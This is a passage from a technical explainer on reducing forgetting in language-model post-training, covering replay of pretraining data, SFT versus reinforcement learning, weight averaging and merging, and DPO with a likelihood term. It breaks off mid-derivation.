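The formula's average error was 0.49% of the total loss. On a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, nearly as large as the benefit of replay for the 1.27-billion-parameter model in the table, so the formula is less precise for this purpose than it sounds. Average loss can also hide a decline in a narrow ability. If French makes up 0.1% of the pretraining text and the loss on French rises by 1.0, the average rises by only 0.001, so a developer who cares about translation has to test it separately.

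### How old data can help with a new task

In Apple's experiments, replaying pretraining text barely affected the loss on the finetuning text, and a small share of replay sometimes lowered that loss when finetuning text was scarce. Developers usually assume that time spent on old text slows learning of the new task, and accept this as a drawback of replay. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied the benefit to finetuning directly. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, including only 4 million distinct target tokens. The general text was C4, a collection of web pages, and the target text was mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instruction-following (Flan).

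In the standard version, the model trained on all the general text first and then made repeated passes over the target data. In the replay version, the researchers moved some general text from the first stage to the second, so the total amount of training stayed the same. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the learning rate and number of passes for the standard version.

They measured the benefit as data efficiency, or how many times more target data the standard version would need to reach the same loss on held-out target text. Replay improved data efficiency by up to 1.87 times, so at best 4 million target tokens with replay were worth about 7.5 million without it. They also tested midtraining, which puts the target data at the end of pretraining under one continuous learning-rate schedule. In the last column of the table, some of the target data could also appear in the first stage.

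| Target data | Replay in finetuning | Replay in midtraining | Midtraining with early target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first column uses standard finetuning as the baseline, and the other two use standard midtraining. The figures follow the paper's text, though one caption lists 1.87 and 2.06 under FineMath instead of Flan.

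Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. Training is unstable for the first few steps after the sudden switch to new data, and replay slightly reduces the instability. They think overfitting is the deeper problem. A model trained many times on the same 4 million tokens starts to learn their quirks, such as an odd phrase or a wrong answer, as if they were rules. Mixing in general text counteracts changes that fit a few examples at the expense of everything else.

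A small calculation shows when such resistance helps. Suppose training has to estimate one number, and the target examples alone give an estimate whose average squared error is 0.25. General text favours a value that differs from the correct one by d. If the general text has weight w, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × 0.25 + w² × d²

When d is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 cuts the error from 0.25 to about 0.07. When d is 1, the same weight raises it to 0.31, though a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 0.20. If there is enough target data to bring the starting error down to 0.025, even a weight of 0.2 raises the error when d is 1. Replay should therefore help most when target data is scarce, and the right amount should be smaller when the general text is very different from the target data. Consistent with this, Kotha and Liang found that code, which C4's filters remove, tolerated less replay than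 mathematics or instructions.

Replay helped less when the model had already seen target data in pretraining. When three quarters of the target data was in the first stage, replay in the second stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Developers can therefore expect less from replay when finetuning a current model into an assistant, since companies such as Alibaba already put instruction data into pretraining.

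The researchers also tested replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For web navigation, they finetuned an instruction-following version on human demonstrations from the Weblinx dataset. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and replay improved it by up to 4.5%. They replayed public instruction data rather than pretraining text, to resemble the model's previous training stage. They scored the model's actions against recorded demonstrations, not on live websites. In a second test, they trained a base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying public web text improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. Public text can therefore help with the new task even under the next-token loss, although that loss made forgetting worse in the Verilog experiment.

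Outside the controlled experiments, replay makes training longer, because the model still needs the same number of steps on target data. If half of all steps use old data, training takes twice as many steps. If 10% do, it takes about 11% more.

Replay also can't replace training on the target data earlier. In the table, early exposure more than doubled the gain in data efficiency for Flan. Early exposure also helped 1-billion-parameter models learn symbolic music notation in experiments from March 2026. Some models were trained on the music as a few percent of their pretraining text and again in finetuning, while others were trained on it only in finetuning. Replay of 10% helped the second group, but they still predicted held-out music less well than models from the first group that had no replay. Raising replay to 20% didn't close the gap. Replay is still worth trying for developers who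 can't change pretraining.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The 1% rule does not carry over from supervised training to reinforcement learning. In supervised training, old and new text share one loss, so the proportion of old text sets its weight. In OpenAI's recipe, the coefficient γ set the weight instead, and even when 80% of the examples were old text, the policy often got worse at predicting it. Part of the reason may be that a supervised run stops when its held-out loss is lowest, whereas reinforcement learning keeps making noisy updates until the developer stops it.

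The benefit for the new task may not carry over either. A policy writes new responses throughout training, so it has no small, fixed set of target text to memorise. It can still overfit to a narrow set of prompts, as Moonshot feared, or to the reward model's errors. But OpenAI's mix slightly lowered the reward on held-out prompts.

The finding about which loss to use seems more likely to carry over to reinforcement learning. A program for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already keeps a frozen reference model in memory. It could also run that model on general text, either public or self-generated, and penalise changes in the policy's predictions there. This would take extra computation but would not require the original pretraining data. Marek and colleagues tried this loss only with supervised finetuning, so it is unknown how well it would work while a reward keeps changing the policy.

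## Which training stage causes forgetting, and can it be repaired without old data?

Replay needs old text or substitute samples. A developer who knew which stage caused the forgetting could instead change that stage, or partly undo its effects afterwards. The evidence about which stage is responsible looks contradictory. In OpenAI's largest models, most of the drop in SQuADv2 performance with worked examples appeared after PPO rather than after supervised finetuning (SFT), which suggests that reinforcement learning caused most of the forgetting. Yet studies that first appeared in 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT.

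### Less forgetting with reinforcement learning

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that already followed instructions. Each run trained a model on one task: IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) or Countdown (a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). The "gain" is the rise in accuracy on that task, and the "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, which also included mathematics problems and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

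| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO produced much larger gains with no drop in the other scores, so the model did not forget more under SFT simply because it learned more.

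The researchers also tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training, which helped in some cases but not reliably. After training on IFEval, the 1-billion-parameter Llama dropped 6.9 points when trained on its own answers and 26.2 when trained on the larger model's. After MMLU, it dropped 34.6 points with its own answers, 28.9 with the larger model's and 0.3 with GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

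Some of the damage from SFT was probably a change in behavior rather than a loss of knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests with GPT-4's, the 8-billion-parameter Llama won 41.6% of comparisons before training. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after GRPO. Two passes over arithmetic puzzles are unlikely to erase all of a model's knowledge about ordinary requests, but they could easily train it to treat every request as a puzzle.

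Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. On MMMU, a general test not used in training, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 40.1% after SFT and rose to 54.2% after reinforcement learning. However, SFT used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues list the same learning rates for both methods, so their comparison is fairer on this point.

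### An example with two modes

Chen and colleagues found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They explain the difference in terms of modes, which are clusters of responses that a policy is likely to produce. The usual theory predicts the opposite result. SFT penalises a policy for giving any demonstration a low probability, so it should spread probability widely and keep old modes. Reinforcement learning lets a policy concentrate on one good mode, so it should abandon the others.

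One way to see why this can fail is to picture every possible response as a point on a line. The policy's probability forms two bumps. The large one, at −3.5, holds 75% of the probability and represents what the model already does well. The small one, at 0.5, holds the other 25% and represents the model's first attempts at a new task. The ideal policy has its large bump at −3 and its small one at 3.5.

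SFT trains only on examples near 3.5. It can make these more likely both by moving the small bump to the right and by giving it more weight, which must come from the large bump. Suppose training adjusts the log-odds between the bumps with a step size of 0.15. Every example belongs to the small bump, so the first step raises its weight from 25% to about 27%. After ten steps its weight is 47%, and the large bump's has fallen from 75% to 53%.

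Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own samples. Three quarters of these come from the large bump, which is already almost in the right place. The rest come from the small bump. Among these, samples further to the right score better, so the small bump moves right without taking weight from the large one.

Chen and colleagues simulated this case and measured the policy's overlap with each ideal bump on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time overlap with the new bump had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.12 under SFT but stayed largely intact under reinforcement learning. The usual theory held when the policy had only one bump, because that bump had to leave its old position to reach the new one. In that case, overlap with the old bump fell by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT.

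Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in the two-bump case when the small bump started at a distance of 4 to 6 from its target instead of 3. Its protection against forgetting therefore depends on the policy already producing something fairly close to the desired response.

### Testing the explanation

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways that might matter. It trains on the policy's own current responses (on-policy data), usually has a KL penalty, and weights each response by its advantage. Chen and colleagues tested these separately. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. Lai and colleagues also concluded that the penalty was not the main cause. These findings fit the InstructGPT results, where even a much stronger penalty did not prevent the losses.

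To test the role of the advantage, Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older method that weights each response by its raw reward. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO in nearly every case, but they also forgot little. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained only 7.5 points on Countdown, and its scores on other tasks rose slightly. The largest drop at this size was 7.7 points, after training on IFEval.

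The remaining explanation is on-policy data. Qwen models finetuned on their own correct answers, with a new set generated at the start of each epoch, matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. In another test, SFT on responses saved during a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO and only slightly more forgetting. Because this method requires a reinforcement learning run first, it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a way to reduce compute.

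The first of these results is a little puzzling because both versions of SFT start by training on answers that the original model wrote, and any difference in their data begins only in the second epoch. Repeating the same answers may cause much of the forgetting, but differences in the training schedule might also contribute.

Lai and colleagues' related explanation is that reinforcement learning makes few harmful updates on questions beyond the model's ability. SFT does nothing to limit such updates. Like GRPO, REINFORCE with a reward of 0 for wrong answers learns nothing from a question when every answer is wrong, so its results also fit this explanation.

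Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proposed in 2025 that how much a model forgets depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the two. On MMLU, for example, the smallest Llama diverged less from its original version when trained on its own answers than when trained on the larger model's, but it forgot more.

### Why InstructGPT's losses came later

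On-policy data cannot be enough to prevent forgetting, because InstructGPT's PPO also trained on the policy's own responses and still caused it. In a smaller experiment, described in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) finetuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. They finetuned the model on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process with the new model for ten rounds. This is much like the round-by-round SFT that worked for Chen and colleagues. But as the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

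The kind of reward may explain much of the difference. If half of a model's answers to a question are correct, keeping only the correct ones gives a distribution with a KL divergence from the model of ln 2, or about 0.69. This falls to 0.11 when 90% are correct and to zero when all are, so training on that question stops by itself. Keeping the best of 32 answers by a reward model's score gives a divergence of about 2.5 in every round, because one answer always scores highest. Training on a learned reward therefore keeps changing the policy long after its answers are good enough, and some of that change comes from the reward model's errors.

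Training length may also matter, since InstructGPT's reading scores drifted downwards in longer runs, but the two sets of runs differ less in length than they first appear to. OpenAI's PPO runs used 256,000 responses, and Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs used about 100,000 to 130,000.

The studies also started from different models. InstructGPT had to turn a lightly finetuned GPT-3 into an assistant, whereas the 2025 studies taught finished assistants one more skill. The small bump in the example above may therefore have had further to move in InstructGPT.

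The SFT also differed between these studies. OpenAI's demonstrations covered many kinds of customer request, so no single format dominated. Chen and colleagues used thousands of answers to one kind of question, which can easily teach a model to answer everything in the same way. Unlike OpenAI's tests, theirs didn't include translation or SQuADv2, so they could have missed the kinds of loss that were largest in InstructGPT.

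These explanations are compatible, but none of the studies varied the reward while keeping the prompts, starting model and tests the same. For now, the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting is safer when limited to verifiable rewards and small models.

### Counting what was lost

Any of these methods can look safer than it is when judged by an average score, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted separately the questions that a model went from answering correctly to answering wrongly after a training stage, and those that went from wrong to right.

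Most of their tests were multiple-choice, so some changes are just luck. The researchers assumed that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying this share before training by the error rate after training gives the losses to expect from luck alone:

chance losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

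Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly both before and after training. Lucky guesses make up 0.4/3, or 13.3%, of all answers, and 40% of those should turn into errors. That is 5.3% of all questions, so an observed loss of 15% becomes an adjusted loss of 9.7%. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. If the model keeps guessing the same way, fewer answers will change by luck, and the formula will subtract too much.

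Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table gives adjusted percentages for some of these combinations, each measured against the model as it was before that training stage.

| Stage | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
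| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
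| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose by about 3 points, even though it could no longer answer 8% of the questions. Losses also varied by subject. Instruction tuning caused Llama 3.1 8B to lose about 25% of the questions in a "culture" category and gain 4%. That category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

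In these released models, SFT caused almost as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, trained by SFT on another model's reasoning, lost about 6% of questions, while QwQ 32B, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, lost about 5%. Harmon and colleagues did not separate the two methods because their results were so similar. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, since developers chose each model's data and settings with more care than a controlled experiment allows, but it suggests that well-prepared SFT need not be destructive.

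Reinforcement learning did not reliably prevent forgetting either. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which Alibaba trained with GRPO, lost 21.4% of questions relative to Qwen2.5-Math, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly. It also sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Models trained heavily on code similarly often put an answer inside a Python program, where the scoring software could not find it. These count as losses for someone using the model, but a better prompt might recover many of them.

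### Averaging the weights before and after

Lin and colleagues tested a repair that requires no old data and no further training. It takes the weights of the model before RLHF, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and averages each pair:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

If a weight was 0.30 before RLHF and 0.50 after it, setting α to 0.25 gives 0.35. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the result from the old model to the new one.

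The toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why this can be worthwhile. Training on reward alone moved both from 0 to 1. If the damage to other text is b², the averages are as follows.

| α | a and b | Reward | Share of reward gain kept | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.56 | 36% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.16 | 96% | 0.64 |
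| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The policy halfway between the two models keeps three quarters of the reward gain with only a quarter of the damage, because most of the reward comes early in the change and most of the damage comes late. Training with a penalty on b ended at a = 2 and b = 0. Averaging can't reach that point because it isn't on the line between the two models.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly every alternative, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and using the KL penalty in PPO. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

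The toy example can't explain why averaging beat early stopping, since both methods reach the same points in it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so their average can use both sets and is less likely to fail when one feature is misleading. They derived this for a simple classifier. This explanation should apply most where different tasks need the same features, which they expected to be in the early layers of the network.

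To check this, they divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the earliest layers improved both the reward and the test scores. They then gave each group its own α. For a chosen average α, such as 0.4, the method searches for the three values that make about 2,000 high-scoring responses from the RLHF model most probable. It adjusts only three numbers and needs only RLHF prompts. Using six or nine groups raised the reward but lowered reading scores, so the extra α values seem to have caused overfitting.

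The layer-wise version also improved Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained on preferences. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These improvements are small but require very few resources.

Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without lowering the reward. This is surprising because their formula then gives 80% of the weight to the model before RLHF, which in the toy example would lose most of the gain. Anyone using the method should test several values and check which model α applies to, since Harmon and colleagues apply it to the earlier one.

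### Merging at every step

Alibaba's Qwen team found that a single average after training often gave up too much of what people preferred. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, instead merged a little at each training step. In their main version, the new weights are

θ_new = θ_old + (1 − α) F(update) + α F(θ_SFT − θ_base)

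The update is the change the ordinary optimiser would make. The last term is the change SFT made to the base model. F keeps a random selection of the numbers and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose the optimiser would lower one weight by 0.4, SFT had earlier raised it by 1.0, and F keeps both numbers. With α at 0.1, the actual change is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.26. In practice α was far smaller. On the smallest model, the benchmark average was highest with α at 0.0000005, and large values made training unstable. The added term pushes the policy further in the direction that SFT had taken, whereas averaging with the SFT model pulls it back towards its starting point.

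Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows changes relative to ordinary DPO training. The benchmark average covers 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, code and reading.

| Model | One average: benchmarks | One average: AlpacaEval | Every step: benchmarks | Every step: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
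| Qwen1.5 1.8B | +0.2 | −0.96 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | −0.2 | −1.65 | +1.1 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.2 | +0.02 | +1.3 | +1.57 |

Merging at each step did better on both measures for all three models. When Lu and colleagues merged less often, preference scores fell towards those of ordinary training, while benchmark scores changed less. When they made DPO's KL penalty very weak, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell to 6.25 with ordinary training but stayed above 6.9 with a variant of step-by-step merging.

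These experiments had little alignment tax to repair. Ordinary DPO left the benchmark average unchanged on the smallest model and raised it slightly on the other two, although some individual skills got worse. The results show that step-by-step merging can improve preference training, but they are weaker evidence that it could reverse losses as large as InstructGPT's. Step-by-step merging also needs memory for an extra set of parameters as large as the model.

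### When averaging breaks the model

Harmon and colleagues averaged three 7-billion-parameter models with the versions they had started from and found that this did not reliably reduce forgetting. The best result came from OpenThinker, an assistant with further training in reasoning. On MMLU, accuracy adjusted for guessing fell from 66.1% for the original assistant to 60.0% for OpenThinker. An average with 80% of the weight on the original scored 67.3% and kept most of OpenThinker's improvement in mathematics.

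Averages with OpenThinker3 scored 25% and 32%, although both parent models scored above 60%. The averaged models often repeated words without giving an answer. Averaging Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model also lowered performance.

The researchers suggest two reasons. They merged only two models, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and their models' weights may have moved unusually far apart. The first reason is unconvincing because Lin and colleagues also merged only two. The second is more plausible because Lin and colleagues averaged models from before and after preference training, whereas OpenThinker3 had gone through large-scale training on reasoning and Qwen2.5-Coder through further pretraining on a large amount of code.

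Averaging two models can fail when their weights are far apart. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3. Averaging these two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the result always outputs 0. Small changes from a shared starting point rarely cause such an extreme failure, but larger changes make it more likely that weights that work together in each model won't work together in the average.

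The studies also measured different things. Lin and colleagues looked for the best trade-off across many values of α, while Harmon and colleagues mostly tried 0.2 and 0.8 and counted the questions that a parent got right and the average got wrong. An average can offer a good trade-off and still get many of these questions wrong.

Even when averaging works, it can restore only abilities the earlier model still had. Averaging InstructGPT with the supervised model it started from might have recovered abilities lost during PPO, but not those lost earlier, in supervised finetuning. OpenAI would have had to include GPT-3 itself in the average to recover those, which might also have brought back some of GPT-3's habit of continuing a request instead of answering it.

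## What replaces the mixed objective when there is no reward model?

The reinforcement learning part of OpenAI's mixed objective needs a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Lu and colleagues used in most of their merging experiments, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Several developers who adopted DPO then added a likelihood term to keep the preferred responses probable. This term resembles OpenAI's pretraining term, but it uses those responses instead of general text.

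### Deriving DPO from the KL penalty

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For any reward r, an exact formula gives the best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x). But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

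r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the rest into that loss gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

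The earlier example with two responses shows how the policy can stand in for a reward model. The reference gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards were 1 and 0, and with β at 0.46 the best policy gave them about 0.9 and 0.1. Working backwards from those probabilities, the difference in reward is

0.46 × ( ln(0.9/0.5) − ln(0.1/0.5) ) ≈ 1.01

which is the true difference of 1, apart from rounding.

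DPO therefore needs no reward model, no value function and no new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO still uses a reference model, but only for the probabilities it assigns to the responses. Because the responses never change, a program can compute these probabilities once and then remove the reference model from memory, as the experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did.

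The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the same formula as in reward modelling, that the policy can represent the best solution, and that training finds it. With limited data, DPO and PPO can behave very differently, because PPO computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO computes its log ratios only on the stored responses. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log ratios grows, so no finite gap minimises it, whatever the value of β.

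### How a preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have changed, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The margin between them has grown by 8, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the preferred response is now about seven times less likely, since e² ≈ 7.4.

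The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the comparisons may contain no information about those. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. A model can give three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. In the only comparison, *a* is preferred to *b*. Any policy that never gives *b* minimises the DPO loss, including one that splits its probability equally between *a* and *c*, the worst response.

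Researchers call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". One proposed cause is that the two responses in a pair are often similar, so an update that makes one less likely also affects the other. Some displacement is also unavoidable if supervised finetuning has already matched the reference model to the preferred responses. Any further change to the model's distribution then lowers their average log-probability, by an amount equal to the KL divergence between the reference model and the new one.

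Displacement is common but not always harmful. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that after one epoch of DPO on Reddit summaries, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned much lower probability to a significant portion of the 92,900 preferred responses. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO made both preferred and rejected responses less probable while the model's performance improved.

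Im, Danieli and colleagues offer an explanation for this in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026). In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. A drop that large in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly all the rest. This is most dangerous when the lost probability goes to responses with the opposite meaning, such as compliance where people preferred a refusal.

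### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy adds the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response:

L = L_DPO − α × log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the response and α is a weight. Lambert notes that developers can add the same term when training a reward model. The combined loss has the same form as OpenAI's PPO-ptx objective, but its terms serve different purposes.

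| Part | PPO-ptx | DPO with a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Preference signal | Reward model's scores for new responses | Labels on stored pairs |
| Link to the reference model | KL penalty on the policy's own responses | Log ratios on the stored pairs |
| Text in the likelihood term | Pretraining passages | Preferred responses |
| Purpose of the likelihood term | Preserve other abilities | Keep preferred responses probable |

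The likelihood term does not prevent displacement. In the example above, suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens and α is 1. The drop in its log-probability from −10 to −12 adds 0.1 to the loss, but the wider margin removes 0.32, so the combined loss still decreases. It would decrease more if the preferred response stayed at −10 and the other fell to −18, which gives the same margin. The term therefore encourages separating the two responses in ways that keep the preferred one probable.

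The likelihood term's influence also grows during training, so a weight that seems negligible at the start can matter a good deal by the end. For a preferred response of 200 tokens, with β at 0.1 and α at 1, DPO initially pulls the response's log-probability upwards with a strength of 0.05, and the likelihood term adds 0.005. The DPO pull weakens as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens. Once that gap has grown by 30, the pull is about 0.0047, slightly weaker than the likelihood term's.

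### Tests on reasoning problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case for the term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, which already followed instructions, and sampled 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, so the labels required no human judgment. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after one round of training on GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

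| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, combining the two losses worked much better than using either alone. Running SFT before DPO did not work as well as combining them, and the probability of correct solutions fell especially clearly during the DPO stage, as expected from the arithmetic above. SFT alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as fast as that of correct ones, presumably because they share so much text.

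The other two tests are weaker evidence for combining the losses. On MATH, imitation alone produced most of the gain, and on ARC-Challenge, DPO alone came within about two points of the combined loss.

The researchers repeated the procedure, using each new model to write the next set of pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Writing new pairs with the updated models helped more than adding pairs to the first round, where doubling the number raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%.

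Pang and colleagues tried four values of α and chose 1. Their pairs came from the model being trained, so both solutions were already fairly probable, and they warn that the term may not be necessary when other models wrote the responses. All their problems also had a single right answer, which makes a preferred solution safe to imitate.

### Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Two large developers used the term in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added it to DPO with a weight of 0.2 to stabilise training, keep the desired formatting and stop the preferred responses from becoming less probable. Meta also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss, because both responses in a pair contain them and the loss would push their probabilities up and down at the same time. Meta had tried PPO too, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

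NVIDIA found that preferred and rejected responses both became steadily less likely during training, even when the preferred ones were of high quality. Gains on one test also tended to come with losses on another. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes adding an SFT loss with a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. NVIDIA thought this loss was especially useful because its preference data did not come from the model being trained. Pang and colleagues were unsure that the term was needed in that case.

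Adding a likelihood term to DPO makes the quality of the preferred responses more important. Plain DPO can learn from a poor response paired with a worse one, but the added term trains the policy to write the poor one. NVIDIA therefore used a reward model to select examples with good preferred responses when no known answer was available, even though the loss no longer included a reward model.

Neither report compares results with and without the term. NVIDIA's DPO stage barely changed the model's scores, raising IFEval from 61.4% to 61.7% and lowering the conversation test MT-Bench from 7.99 to 7.90. The large gains came in three further rounds of training, which used how far apart the reward model's scores were as well as which response scored higher. Those rounds kept an SFT term with a weight of 0.00001 and raised IFEval to 79.9%.

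### Why imitation might guard against overoptimisation

Liu and colleagues argue that the SFT loss does more than correct a quirk of DPO. In their account, it protects the policy from overoptimisation. They imagine an adversary that chooses the reward function after seeing the policy. The adversary wants the policy to score badly but pays a price if its rewards contradict the comparisons. Write L(r) for the ordinary reward model loss. The policy tries to maximise, and the adversary to minimise,

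η × ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL ) + L(r)

E_π[r] is the policy's average reward, E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline set of responses, and η sets the adversary's strength. If the comparisons contain no information about response c, the adversary can give it a very low reward without increasing L(r), so the policy gains nothing by making c more likely. Giving a very low reward to a response that people repeatedly preferred would make L(r) much larger.

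Under certain conditions, the order of the two choices does not matter, so the policy can respond to a fixed reward. Its best response is then the formula at the start of DPO's derivation, for which the average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z. The objective becomes

L(r) + η × ( β log Z − E_base[r] )

Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as before, turns L(r) into the DPO loss. The log Z terms cancel, and apart from a constant, what remains is

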